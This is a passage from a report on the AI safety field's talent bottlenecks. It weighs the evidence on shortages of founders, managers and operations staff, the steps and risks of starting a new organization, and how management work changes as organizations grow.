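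Research skills are surprisingly rare among the leadership posts, given how often employers told MATS that they lacked senior researchers. This may be because the posts were selected by leadership words in their titles, which would miss a senior research scientist who would supervise four juniors. The labels also record only the most important skills, and a director may need to understand research even where the labels omit it.

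Zurek identified 440 posts at 53 nonprofits. Of these, 205 had the research label and only 30, or about ten a year, had both the management and operations labels. If growing organizations need the people in those ten posts most, a few good hires could make a large difference. But a program that trained hundreds of such managers a year would have trouble placing them.

Ten a year is certainly too low an estimate of total demand. Zurek pointed out that organizations fill many senior posts without advertising them, and the 53 nonprofits are only those she could identify. A broader definition also gives a much larger number. While looking for work, Linnik checked four job boards between August 12 and September 17, 2025, and found 25 generalist posts in AI safety that were relevant to his skills. That rate would give about 250 posts a year, close to the 300 people whom fellowships for non-research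 work expect to train in 2026. But many of those fellows will be too junior for the posts, and people who never took a fellowship can also apply.

Neither count measures scarcity, because a job ad that led to a good hire in two weeks looks the same in the data as one that stayed open for a year.

### The missing evidence on founders

Surveys of employers can reveal a shortage of operations heads more easily than a shortage of founders, because no employer has a vacancy for the founder of a different organization. Surveys of existing organizations also leave out people who gave up on an idea because they could not find a co-founder, and people whose organization closed after six months. Most of the leaders who respond either founded an organization that survived or joined one.

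Kairos and Constellation list founders among the hardest people to find, based on what senior people in the field said. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring and found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. Everything she found on the subject rested on anecdotes or on reasoning from vague information. She also knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders.

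Zurek guessed that the field could use more founders, but she thought it equally possible that enough people could found organizations and had too little support. She estimated that the number of AI safety organizations founded each year is in the low tens, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. She had been in the field for four months and presented these numbers as guesses. Her finding shows how poor the published evidence is, and it is not evidence that founders are plentiful.

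In his 2023 account, Hobbhahn was no longer worried about operations, but suggested that people with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical ability to choose good research might be fairly rare. He offered this as one possible reason why so few organizations existed, but gave no data to support it.

Incubators could provide better evidence with little effort. If an incubator with 20 places repeatedly found only eight applicants worth admitting, this would suggest a shortage of founders. If it found 60 but could fund only ten, the shortage would be of something other than founders. Zurek included this kind of information in her list of data that somebody should publish.

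### What a hard-to-fill post does not prove

Suppose an organization takes nine months to find a head of operations and two months to find a junior researcher. The head of operations is harder to find, but filling that post will not increase the number of researchers if a lack of supervision limits how many the organization can take on.

No published study reports asking which hire would add the most researchers. An interviewer could ask a director how many more researchers the organization would employ next year if it had another senior researcher, a head of operations, or half a million dollars. The answers would still be guesses, but they would address the disputed question of how much each addition would increase the number of researchers.

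The 2025 MATS interviews provide the most relevant evidence. Interviewees explained how a shortage of supervision limited hiring, which supports the claim that a lack of experienced people keeps researchers out of work. But the shortage they described was of scientific supervisors, not managers or operations staff.

Kairos and Constellation claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that this limits how well the field can turn money and ideas into results. They were careful not to claim that generalists are more valuable. Their account of hiring supports the claim that generalists are harder to find, but showing that this limits the field's results would also require evidence about what organizations did after they filled such posts.

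Most of the people who collected this evidence had a stake in the answer, since they run training programs or give career advice. BlueDot, for example, ended its summary by recommending its own course. Linnik and Ismaili disclosed that they were trying to enter the field as generalists and had first planned to create fellowships for people like themselves. MATS's stake in some of its findings is less obvious, because it mainly trains junior researchers and its interviewees said that organizations could not absorb many of them.

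The studies are also less independent than they look. The two rounds of MATS interviews, the survey of 38, Kairos and Constellation's conversations and BlueDot's interviews add up to about 130 responses, in a field of perhaps 115 to 150 organizations. Interviewers tend to approach prominent organizations, so the same leaders have probably answered several times. Most respondents are anonymous, so nobody can remove the duplicates.

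Later writers have also relied on earlier ones. Linnik and Ismaili read more than 15 published sources before their first interviews and began by assuming that generalists have too few ways into the field. Zurek warned that her review depends heavily on a few prolific sources, particularly MATS and Ryan Kidd. Kidd, Linnik and Ismaili gave her feedback on the review. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes the agreement among the five articles weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

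### Vacancy times, offers and pay

Better hiring records could settle some of these disputes, especially records that compare posts within the same organization. Suppose a research institute took ten months to appoint a head of operations. If it also took nine months to appoint a researcher, its slow hiring process would explain most of the delay. If it appointed the researcher in two months, a shortage of operations candidates would be more likely.

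Records of offers would help identify the kind of shortage. If candidates refuse all three of an organization's offers, it has found suitable people but cannot attract them, perhaps because of pay or location. An organization that makes no offer after 670 applications either lacks suitable applicants or fails to recognize them. Independent assessors could reread a sample of the rejected applications to find out which. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees reported spending 30 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, the first pass through all 670 would have taken less than six hours.

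In most labor markets, employers offer more money for skills they cannot find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that leaders often earn no more than technical researchers, which is odd if leaders are the scarcer group. Employers may be less short of leaders than they say, or donors and internal pay scales may prevent them from offering more. BlueDot reported that the organizations it spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. 80,000 Hours says that salaries in the field have risen, but gives no figures by role. Comparing pay for chiefs of staff and researchers since 2023 would show whether employers have begun to compete for managers.

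Nobody seems to have published vacancy times, offer rates or pay for a reasonable sample of AI safety organizations. Even complete vacancy records would miss some of the shortage. When a director leaves and the search for a successor fails, a researcher may take over out of duty. The vacancy then disappears from the records, and the organization has one fewer researcher.

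## Starting an organization: what founders do and why few people try

The best evidence on founding comes from people who have tried it. They describe roughly the same steps: choosing an agenda, finding co-founders, working together for a trial period, registering a legal entity or joining a host organization, raising the first money and making the first hires. The steps don't always happen in this order, and some founders change their agenda after registering a company.

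### From an agenda to the first hires

An agenda is a set of research questions, with a reason to think that answering them would make AI safer. Choosing one takes research judgment and knowledge of what others are already doing. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the founder of Formation Research describes starting with a nearly finished master's degree in AI, a BlueDot course and an idea about oligarchies that rely on AI. The idea became a project on lock-in, in which some group gains power that nobody can later undo. The founder now plans to study secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that covertly serve one person or group. The founder learned fastest from people who had already thought about the same subject.

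Even a sensible agenda can fail if AI companies soon do the same work. Ronak Mehta and a partner from an incubator started Coordinal Research to automate safety experiments, and at first they lived on their savings. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, made an early version of their software redundant. Mehta concluded that companies build most such tools anyway, and faster than an outsider can.

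Finding a co-founder takes good judgment of people and an early, frank talk about who decides what. Many of these partnerships break up. Mehta parted from two co-founders between October 2025 and January 2026, on good terms both times, and thought he should have done it sooner. He came to suspect that funders and investors who insist on a co-founder do so partly to protect themselves. Formation's founder had no co-founder. He or she asked several acquaintances to act as unofficial trustees, who met for about an hour each quarter and gave advice. Some later joined the legal board.

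Hobbhahn recommended that two to five people work together for about six months before committing, to see whether they get on and whether the agenda is sound, and disband if it isn't. He suggested that funders offer such groups a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000. The group needs to decide early what result would justify continuing, and to show its work to outsiders. Mehta rarely thought his work was ready to show, and when he gave the program to a friend more than a year after he began, the friend couldn't work out how to use it.

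The group then needs a legal form, which affects who can fund it. It can register as a nonprofit or a company, or join a fiscal sponsor. Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, or $25,000 to $50,000 on a budget of $500,000. A sponsor's rules can also slow decisions about hiring and spending. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* recommends sponsors mainly for new and small organizations, which gain most from having administration in place from the first day.

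The usual problem at this step is delay. After a month, two first-time founders had drafted a founders' agreement and a funding proposal but couldn't tell which kind of help they needed, so they wrote *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?* Coordinal's founders hesitated for months between a nonprofit and a company, until Mehta registered a company in a day. Formation joined a sponsor and later became independent. Its founder had help from BlueDot and Impact Ops, a firm that does administration for nonprofits, and legal matters took only about 5 percent of the founder's time. The *Founder Toolkit* of March 2026 lists several sponsors, one of which hosts more than 600 charitable projects of all kinds.

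To raise money, a founder has to persuade funders who have little evidence to judge by. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, the host of *Into AI Safety*, that the standard way for researchers to do this is to publish a strong paper and get a reference from a leading researcher. Founders have no standard way, although references help them too. Large funders often give a new nonprofit three to six months of seed money, and Mehta complained of grant decisions that took six months. If a founder has six months of money and the next decision takes six months, they have to apply again immediately, before the first grant has produced any results.

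Coordinal raised $125,000 from an investor. More than half went on computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for at most six months. Mehta wondered whether grants that small do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for the work. One potential funder had turned him down because he gave no cost-benefit estimate. He had thought such estimates meaningless but later wrote that he should have compromised. Venture capital was no easier to raise, because investors mostly wanted security products.

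Once founders start hiring, they have to recruit, delegate and manage. Some never reach that stage. Formation's founder needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress, and was still looking for a founding team about a year and a half after an early grant application. Mehta tried to be organizer, research engineer and infrastructure engineer at once. By contrast, Hobbhahn thought the applicants in Apollo's first hiring round, in 2023, could have staffed a handful of new organizations. He also believed many people would join a new organization as soon as somebody else committed to starting it.

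### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In September 2023 Hobbhahn argued, drawing partly on Apollo's applicants, that more people should start AI safety organizations and that funders should let them try. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many able people as places in AI safety. He thought existing organizations were growing too slowly to employ them, and that little would be lost if a new one failed.

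Hobbhahn estimated that about twice as many people as there were places could contribute within a month of starting a job, and about 20 times as many could do so within six months if somebody mentored them well. He said he had no solid method. He drew on Apollo's applications, people he thought other employers and training programs had wrongly rejected, MATS graduates who struggled to find work, and conversations with people who were hiring.

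Impressions like these can count the same person many times. If the same 40 able people apply to ten organizations with two posts each, every organization sees 20 able applicants per post, but the field has only two per post. Hobbhahn knew that people apply to several places, and he may have allowed for it, but he did not say how.

He based the claim about growth on a comparison he called speculative. If making AI safe were as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, it would need 130,000 to 400,000 people, about a thousand times as many as worked on it then. He thought a handful of existing organizations could grow the field tenfold in four years, but he wanted it to happen in two, which he thought would require new organizations.

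Growing tenfold requires growth of 78 percent a year over four years, or 216 percent a year over two. Between 2022 and 2025 the field grew by about 40 percent a year, including new organizations. Hobbhahn seems to have been too optimistic about how fast existing organizations could grow, which strengthens his case for new ones.

He argued that little is lost when a new organization fails, because most of its staff would not otherwise have found work in AI safety and they can take their new skills to another organization. But a new organization also takes up other people's time. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) working mainly on technical safety grants, replied that she did not have the staff to assess many such proposals. New organizations, especially those with young founders, had often brought complications that academic grants had not. She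 therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do a doctorate.

More money has since become available, at least in total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported more than $1 billion in giving across all causes, over 50 percent more than the year before. Grantmakers' time is still scarce. In May 2026, the same funder's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claimed that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could vet projects for them or find founders.

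The surplus of able people is harder to track. Hobbhahn had wanted at least half of MATS participants to find a job straight after the program, a goal he thought was far off. In late 2025 Kidd said that about 80 percent of all MATS alumni were working on AI safety. That figure doesn't show how quickly they found work, but it suggests that those who get into the program now do fairly well. A much smaller share of applicants now gets in. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gives acceptance rates of 33 percent for summer 2022 and 4.3 percent for summer 2025. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the rejected applicants could do useful research.

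### Kidd's case: status, caution and funders

In a later version of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that applications for MATS fellowships were growing by 80 percent a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by 25 percent. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher would double in two years. Kidd wanted the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years, but at 25 percent a year it would grow only sixfold. He thought that founders and training programs were the main limits on growth, and that the field discouraged people from founding organizations.

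He blamed status first. In AI safety, researchers tend to get more respect than people who build organizations, and often better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. He pointed out that successful founders such as Hobbhahn, Shlegeris and Beth Barnes of METR, which measures what AI models can do, mostly have research-heavy jobs. The 80,000 Hours podcast rarely interviewed other kinds of founders.

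Another explanation that fits the same facts is that research organizations do better under researchers. Kidd's critics also doubted that founders lack status. A MATS mentor whom others called Neel, apparently the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, thought founders already had high status once their organization had some momentum. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wasn't sure the field still undervalued founders, given how many new projects there were. But a third, who also recruits for the field, knew several capable builders who had left. This commenter thought people expect builders to ignore poor status if they are truly committed, but readily forgive researchers for choosing work that interests them.

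The financial incentives to start an AI safety nonprofit are weaker than those to start a technology company. A technology founder may own shares worth a fortune if the company succeeds. *Co-found Lens Academy with me*, an advertisement for a co-founder at an AI safety nonprofit, described a job with long hours, no shares, and a fairly basic salary until the founders raised more money. A capable engineer can earn more at an AI company without risking six months of unpaid work.

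Kidd's next explanation was that people who worry about an AI catastrophe tend to be skeptical and averse to risk, while people who start companies tend to be neither. He gave no data, and the record of his own program, MATS, is some evidence against this explanation. About 10 percent of its alumni have founded something, although he did little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting anyone interested to speak to him. If recent groups are like earlier ones, a program of about 100 fellows produces about ten founders. However, MATS alumni are a highly selected group, and Kidd didn't say how many of their projects hired staff.

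One commenter argued that founders in AI safety should be cautious. Investors can back bold founders because they can lose only what they put in, but a misguided safety organization might make the danger from AI worse with no such limit. Kidd thought few start-ups could do much harm compared with the whole economy's effort to make AI more capable. His exceptions were a new company building frontier models and an advocacy group that turned people against the cause.

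Finally, Kidd accused grantmakers of slowing the growth of young organizations, sometimes on purpose. He cited an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement, after which the AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year. Cotra's reply to Hobbhahn supports part of this. She openly set a higher bar for new organizations, though a lack of staff was one of her reasons.

Some funders now look for founders themselves. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of a funder's AI governance team advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders, offered $5,000 for a successful referral, and expected trouble finding enough qualified recruiters. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, founders are scarce too, but grantmakers can find more by searching longer. Much of Coefficient Giving's success with new organizations came from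 people outside its immediate network, which suggests the field has been overlooking some potential founders.

### Whether agendas are scarcer than founders

A founder without a research agenda worth pursuing adds little, and some people think the field lacks good agendas more than it lacks founders. Hobbhahn answered that a new group could spend its first year repeating published work, extending it, or taking on projects that other organizations had no time for. Its members would develop their own ideas along the way. He thought many people he knew who had never led research could run an agenda for three to ten staff.

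Kidd believed that existing agendas had plenty of room for new organizations, including in AI governance and AI control (the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm). Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* objected that nobody needs a fifth company to test AI models or a fourth laboratory to study their inner workings. This commenter thought that people should found an organization because everyone else has missed a problem, and that founders who circulate pitches and ask investors for advice will hear about problems everyone has already noticed. Kidd replied that only three or four testing organizations had reached a decent size, which was very few for models that change constantly and can go wrong in many ways.

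Hobbhahn and Kidd have the stronger argument if the aim is to employ more researchers, because a group that extends someone else's agenda still needs staff. It is less clear how much the field would learn from that work. Nanda, if it was him, expected most attempts to found an interpretability organization to fail, even though the agenda already exists.

### Fast growth and quality

Kidd said he did not really understand the worry that growth would dilute the field, since grantmakers and training programs could turn down weak candidates if more of them applied. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought this naive. He argued that people who want money or a place in the field learn what selectors look for and imitate it, so every test becomes less informative as more people apply. He added that people who have built an identity around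 the field may press it to lower its standards, and compared them to the many people who now press elite universities to admit more students and inflate grades.

The two then argued about MATS. Kidd claimed that its standards had risen with every program, and cited mentors' ratings, coding scores, job placements and the falling acceptance rate. Habryka thought it obvious that the typical participant had become worse, and said that half of the participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He did not accept the falling acceptance rate as evidence of higher standards, because he would also expect it if more people were trying to game the selection.

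Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different things. Kidd agreed that more mentors now look mainly for skill in running experiments, whereas Habryka cares most about whether people understand the risk. A participant in both the fourth and eighth programs thought quality had slipped slightly. The earlier group had more people who impressed him, but also more who were very incompetent. He had met some later participants who weren't particularly concerned about the risk, though he thought most were very concerned. So Kidd may be right that MATS trains better researchers, and Habryka may be right that fewer of them would make good founders.

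A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* tied the worry to how fast the field grows. If growth is slow enough, newcomers have time to learn from people already in the field and then teach the next arrivals. This resembles Penrose's limit, applied to a whole field instead of a firm. The argument would favor steady growth over a sudden rush, but nobody has measured how fast is too fast.

### Judgment without a market

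Habryka argued that founders of AI safety nonprofits need their own understanding of which problems matter, because a nonprofit can do useless work for years if its donors like it, while a company that makes something useless soon runs out of customers. He would most like to see organizations started by people who have shown this judgment in their public writing, or who have a mentor with good judgment. If the field simply encouraged young people to found something, he expected many of them to build training environments for AI models, sell them to the large AI companies and describe this as safety work. He suspected, without much confidence, that this would make matters worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet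 that there would be many more within a year or two.

Feedback from donors can be a poor guide for founders. *Arkose is closing* announced the end of a nonprofit that had held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals, 78 percent of whom said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Arkose closed for lack of funding. A commenter who thought it had done a good job regretted that outsiders learned so little about the funders' reasons. The funders may have known something important, but other founders could not learn from it.

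Another critic of Kidd's essay feared that founders who depend on one large funder, and on the good opinion of people at AI companies, will end up doing what the funder and those people want. MATS shows how this can happen even with good intentions. Kidd told Haimes that he had tried early on to understand how Open Philanthropy made decisions, and had then chosen mentors with a committee of the experts the funder would consult. When Haimes called this an orange flag, Kidd replied that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting the funder for at least two and a half years. MATS also picks some committee members and mentors for their unusual views.

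People who go through a well-intentioned AI safety program can also end up making AI more capable. A former recruiter for workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, said that the participant whose mind he had most clearly changed left his job a few months later and went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. Kidd estimated that about 2 percent of MATS alumni do such work at the leading companies.

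If this objection is right and good founders need rare judgment as well as energy, they are scarcer than Kidd supposed. Raising the status of founding would then mostly attract people without that judgment, and the field would do better to help the few who have it.

### Whether founders must be researchers

The founders of the best-known research organizations are mostly researchers, and Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research start-ups. An executive at Redwood Research explained that whoever runs such an organization needs to understand both its main product, research, and its main input, talented researchers. Nanda would accept a founder who knew little about AI safety if a co-founder knew the field well. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

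One reader asked whether Apollo had met that test, and another named its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined shortly after the start and had plenty of experience, though apparently none in AI safety. Kidd reminded Nanda that he too had written few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. People evidently don't need experience at the start, even for research, if they learn fast.

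Examples outside research are more varied. Kidd has a doctorate in physics, but he had also run student groups, and he took part in the first MATS program before helping to run the next. On the podcast BlueDot Stories, he described his move from the laboratory to building organizations. He credited BlueDot's growth partly to experience with a student group in Cambridge. Habryka, however, thought MATS suffered because almost none of its staff were great researchers, which made it harder for them to steer the program.

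Two failed companies do not settle whether a founder needs to be able to do technical research. The founder of AISafety.com did not feel competent to do it and started a company instead. In the *Retrospective* on its failure, he blamed rapid progress in language models and the ordinary difficulties of start-ups. Mehta could do technical research, and his company failed too. Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million partly because it wanted more research experience. A research organization probably needs at least one founder who can tell good research from bad, but that person does not also have to keep the accounts or raise money.

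### How many research posts a new organization adds

Suppose that a new organization has a 40 percent chance of survival and would employ 12 researchers if it survived, half of whom would otherwise have found equal work elsewhere. With a survival chance p, N researchers and a share e with equal work elsewhere, the expected number of added posts is

p × N × (1 − e) = 0.4 × 12 × 0.5 = 2.4.

The founders also give up their own research. The comparison covers four years and assumes two founders who would both otherwise have been researchers. If the organization survives, they do no research in that time. If it fails, it closes after a year and they go back to research. On average they give up 4.4 years of research between them, equal to 1.1 posts over the four years, which leaves a gain of 1.3 posts. The table changes one assumption at a time and ignores anything the staff of a failed organization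 achieve before it closes.

| Assumption changed | Expected added posts | After subtracting the founders' research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 20% chance of survival | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 60% chance of survival | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 researchers | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 24 researchers | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One in ten has equal work elsewhere | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Nine in ten have equal work elsewhere | 0.5 | −0.6 |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the organization needs only a chance of survival above 11 percent to add research, because failed founders soon return to other work. If failures took three years instead of one, the gain in the original example would fall from 1.3 posts to 0.7. Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost by failing therefore depends on founders recognizing failure early and stopping.

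The organization reduces the total amount of research if more than about 77 percent of its staff would have found equal work elsewhere. In 2023 Hobbhahn thought most of the people he had in mind had no such alternative. An organization that hires only people every employer wants is much closer to the last row.

Even that row may be too pessimistic, because the old employer can fill the vacancy when a researcher leaves for a new organization. If it finds somebody just as good among dozens of qualified applicants, the field loses nothing, and the gain in the original example is 4.8 posts instead of 2.4. But if the new organization hires a senior researcher who was supervising four juniors, the old employer may find no replacement, leaving the juniors without a supervisor. A founder who hires able juniors and can supervise them adds far more to the field than one who recruits established staff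 from other organizations.

The formula also counts every post as a gain, which Habryka would dispute. If one in four surviving organizations did as much harm as each of the others did good, the expected gain before subtracting the founders' research would halve, to 1.2 posts.

Habryka's remaining objection was that people who want the field to grow should join a large organization that can already absorb many staff, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research nonprofit FAR.AI, though he thought the consequences of joining many of them would be quite bad. Kidd disagreed but gave no figures. Suppose that each of the two founders could instead manage six researchers at an existing organization that can fund 12 more but has nobody to manage them. If half of the 12 would otherwise have found equal work, the founders would add six posts as managers, compared with 2.4 as founders. This holds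 only if the organization would otherwise leave the two management posts empty. If it could find other managers nearly as good, the founders would add almost nothing by taking the jobs and would do more by starting something new.

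## Running an organization as it grows: management and operations work

Once a founder has hired a few people, somebody has to manage them, recruit the next ones, and handle finances and legal matters. In an organization of five, one or two people can do this alongside their research, but an organization of 50 needs several people doing it full-time.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how AI safety organizations divide this work. The table shows a plausible division at three sizes, based on job descriptions and the histories of a few organizations. Organizations vary a good deal, and the boundaries at 10 and 30 staff are approximate.

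| | Under 10 staff | 10 to 30 staff | 30 to 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Founders | Founders and a few senior researchers | Team leads, within the chief executive's priorities |
| People management | Founders | Team leads and a first research manager | Managers, who report to directors |
| Hiring | Founders | Operations lead runs the round, researchers judge candidates | Recruiting lead runs the round, team leads judge candidates |
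| Money and law | Founder, with a fiscal sponsor or outside accountant | Operations lead, with outside accountants and lawyers | Chief operating officer, with finance staff and often a lawyer |

### Fewer than ten staff

A lone researcher with a personal grant needs no payroll, board or expenses policy. Once the researcher hires an employee, the organization needs a legal entity or a host, an employment contract, a way to pay tax on wages, and accounts that separate its money from the founder's. A founder who still treats the grant as personal income may be unable to show a funder where the money went.

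With these basics in place, a small team can coordinate largely by talking. Five people form only ten pairs, so everybody can know what everybody else is doing. Some small teams have a chief operating officer (COO), who may personally lead a hiring round or run an event. 80,000 Hours reports that even these COOs almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants.

### From 10 to 30 staff

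The number of pairs of colleagues grows much faster than the number of staff. A staff of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 105 for 15 people and 435 for 30. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but the founder can no longer assume that news will reach everyone who needs it. Two teams may spend a month building the same testing software without knowing it.

Small decisions also take more of the founder's time as the organization grows. Suppose each employee asks the founder to make two a week, about a purchase or a travel date, and each decision takes 15 minutes. With five employees, that takes two and a half hours of the founder's week, and with 18 it takes nine. If the founder of the larger organization goes to a conference for a week, 36 decisions have to wait.

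The usual remedy is to write down who can make which decisions. Team leads might approve purchases up to $2,000, for example, and the operations lead might sign standard contracts. Research direction is harder to hand over, because the founder's judgment may be the reason the organization exists. But a founder who insists on approving every experiment will delay the senior researchers, who will then delay their juniors.

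### From 30 to 100 staff

At this size, many employees have never worked closely with the founder, and some managers manage other managers. Arrangements that depended on everybody knowing one another start to cause trouble. If the founder negotiated each salary separately, two people who do the same job may find out that one earns $30,000 more. An accountant who comes in one day a week may not be able to tell the COO whether the organization can afford six more staff.

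80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If it succeeds, at least half of its employees will have worked there for less than a year. They will need to learn from written instructions or from colleagues who are busy hiring.

Effective Ventures grew without updating its systems. It consisted of two linked charities, one American and one British, that legally housed effective altruism projects such as 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact. According to Zach Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the charities had designed their governance for a much smaller organization. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects and held tens of millions of dollars more than before. Neither had a chief executive, so their boards made the main decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started that July and covered every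 project operating in Britain. The American charity had no full-time counterpart.

That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable foundation had given Effective Ventures money. An independent investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the charities suddenly faced difficult legal questions with too few people to handle them. They appointed two chief executives, which by Robinson's count cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. Robinson, one of the new chief executives, thought many of the reforms would have been wise without the crisis. Clarifying the relationship between the two charities, for example, would have been cheaper and easier earlier, because lawyers charge more for urgent work and few people wanted to write policies during a regulator's inquiry.

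Effective Ventures hosted many unrelated projects in two countries, so its legal problems were worse than those a single 60-person research institute would normally have. Its shortage of executives is more common. A board that meets every few weeks can oversee a director, but it would be slow at doing the director's job.

### The main posts

An organization's first non-research hire is often an operations lead. In a team of 12, the operations lead might renew the insurance, answer the accountant's questions and book interviews on the same day. Much of the job is handling small problems so that researchers don't have to.

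A COO has more say in how the organization works. 80,000 Hours describes a COO as someone who helps make strategic decisions and then implements them by deciding who reports to whom, how the organization hires and what it pays. One expert compared the job to strategy consulting, except that a COO stays to carry out the advice. In a growing organization, the COO may hire a director of operations to take over the daily work. Job titles are unreliable, though, since an organization of eight people may call its operations lead a COO.

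A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive, and the duties depend on what the leader needs. Some chiefs of staff sit in on most meetings, manage the leader's inbox and follow up on decisions. Others take over one part of the leader's work completely. One told 80,000 Hours about leading an important hiring round and drafting the chief executive's public statements. This gave the chief executive more time for urgent strategic questions. MATS promoted a former research manager to chief of staff.

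Recruiting leads start looking for candidates before there is a vacancy. They work out with other staff what a job requires, design work tests and keep the hiring round moving. They can also help the rest of the field by recommending their second-choice candidates to other employers.

Program managers run programs such as fellowships, workshops and conferences. They propose the program, decide what would count as success and check afterward whether it succeeded. In its job ad *Program Manager*, MATS seeks someone to design and run the systems that find, select and support researchers. MATS has about 300 fellows a year, so a small fault in such a system can affect many people. For example, if a selection test wrongly rejects one in ten good applicants, a program that would otherwise have filled its 300 places with good applicants has to replace about 30 of them.

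### A research manager's week

*About my Job* is an account by a MATS research manager who worked in London in 2025, mostly with fellows who had stayed on after the main program. Each fellow also had a mentor, who supervised the research.

The research manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They discussed progress and well-being, looked for weaknesses in the next experiment, set goals for the following week, and worked out what to ask the mentor. Follow-up took about another hour per fellow, though this varied a lot from week to week. It included commenting on draft papers, helping with grant or job applications, and sorting out computer access or unpaid expense claims. The manager also summarized meetings for mentors, leaving out anything sensitive, so that mentors could spend their time with fellows on research.

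The manager found it hard to criticize fellows' plans but deliberately tried to. According to the account, a fellow whose manager is always encouraging can end up running experiments that teach nobody anything. The manager did not always need deep technical knowledge, because asking about priorities, colleagues and doubts was often useful in itself.

An hour and a half per fellow is close to the two hours of management per junior in the earlier example of research managers and supervision. At that rate, six fellows would take nine hours a week, leaving most of the working week for other things. The author spent less than half the week on direct research management and called this atypical. As a senior research manager, the author looked after half as many fellows as before, met weekly with other research managers and took over their hardest cases. The London team also met once a week to discuss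 difficult situations without naming the people involved. The author spent the rest of the time on internal projects, which at various times included events, policies, a catering system and the search for a new office.

MATS's *Senior Research Manager* says that people promoted to this post start by managing three or four research managers. If each research manager supports six fellows, one senior research manager oversees support for 18 to 24. The program still needs enough mentors for all those fellows.

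### Mistakes in the first year

In 2026 an operations specialist described four mistakes that new organizations tend to make in their first year. The writer had spent 12 years setting up operations for young nonprofits in other fields, but was new to AI safety and asked readers to point out anything that did not apply there.

The first mistake is to start without a board, basic policies or an agreement about who decides what. Founders who get on well may see no need for these until they disagree. For example, an AI company might offer them a large grant that one founder wants to take and the other thinks would compromise their research. Without an agreed way to decide, this disagreement can become a dispute about who runs the organization.

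Founders also put off legal and financial basics, such as accounts, data protection and records of board decisions. In the worst case, the organization cannot legally accept money or hire anyone. More commonly, a researcher who has left another job cannot start for two months because nobody has set up payroll.

The third mistake is having no regular way to coordinate. The writer argued that an organization with more than two people needs a routine for working out who is doing what, by when, and how their work fits together. Otherwise everyone asks the founder. A half-hour meeting on Mondays might be enough for a team of six.

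Founders often hire for the most visible gap instead of the one that most holds the organization back. A researcher who has started an organization may hire a second engineer because the experiments are late, when they are late because the founder spends two days a week on administration. The writer thought the best early hire for such a founder was often someone to take over operations.

This last piece of advice suits some organizations better than others. Formation Research's founder, for example, had outside help and spent so little time on legal matters that a full-time operations hire might have had little to do. The administration firm Impact Ops took a similar view of the order of hiring, but not of the particular post. *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact* says the firm hired generalists first, to develop its services and find clients, and specialists later.

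### When knowledge leaves with staff

An organization that avoids all four mistakes can still depend too heavily on what particular employees remember. In interviews with operations and hiring staff in early 2026, one person described a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it made decisions. To find out why it did things a certain way, the interviewee had to trace the answer through a series of former employees. Others described similar consequences, but only one raised missing processes as a general problem, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

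Even if turnover is a moderate 15 percent a year, only about 38 percent of the original employees remain after six years. When the one person who understands the visa process leaves, the next person has to learn it from scratch, perhaps while a new researcher waits for permission to work.

Written processes take time to produce and can quickly go out of date in a young organization. A team of four that changes its hiring process after every round may not need a manual for it. Written instructions are more useful for tasks that recur, have legal consequences or are handled by only one person, such as payroll, visas and closing a departing employee's accounts.

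### Work that an organization can buy or borrow

A small organization can pay an accounting firm by the month and a lawyer by the hour instead of employing its own, but it still needs somebody who knows when to call them and can judge their advice. Robinson found that outside lawyers' advice on what Effective Ventures could say in public was often too broad, and that when pressed for their reasoning, the lawyers described less risk than they had first suggested. His team was slow to loosen the policy on public statements because the few people who could work on it had little spare time and often put other urgent tasks first.

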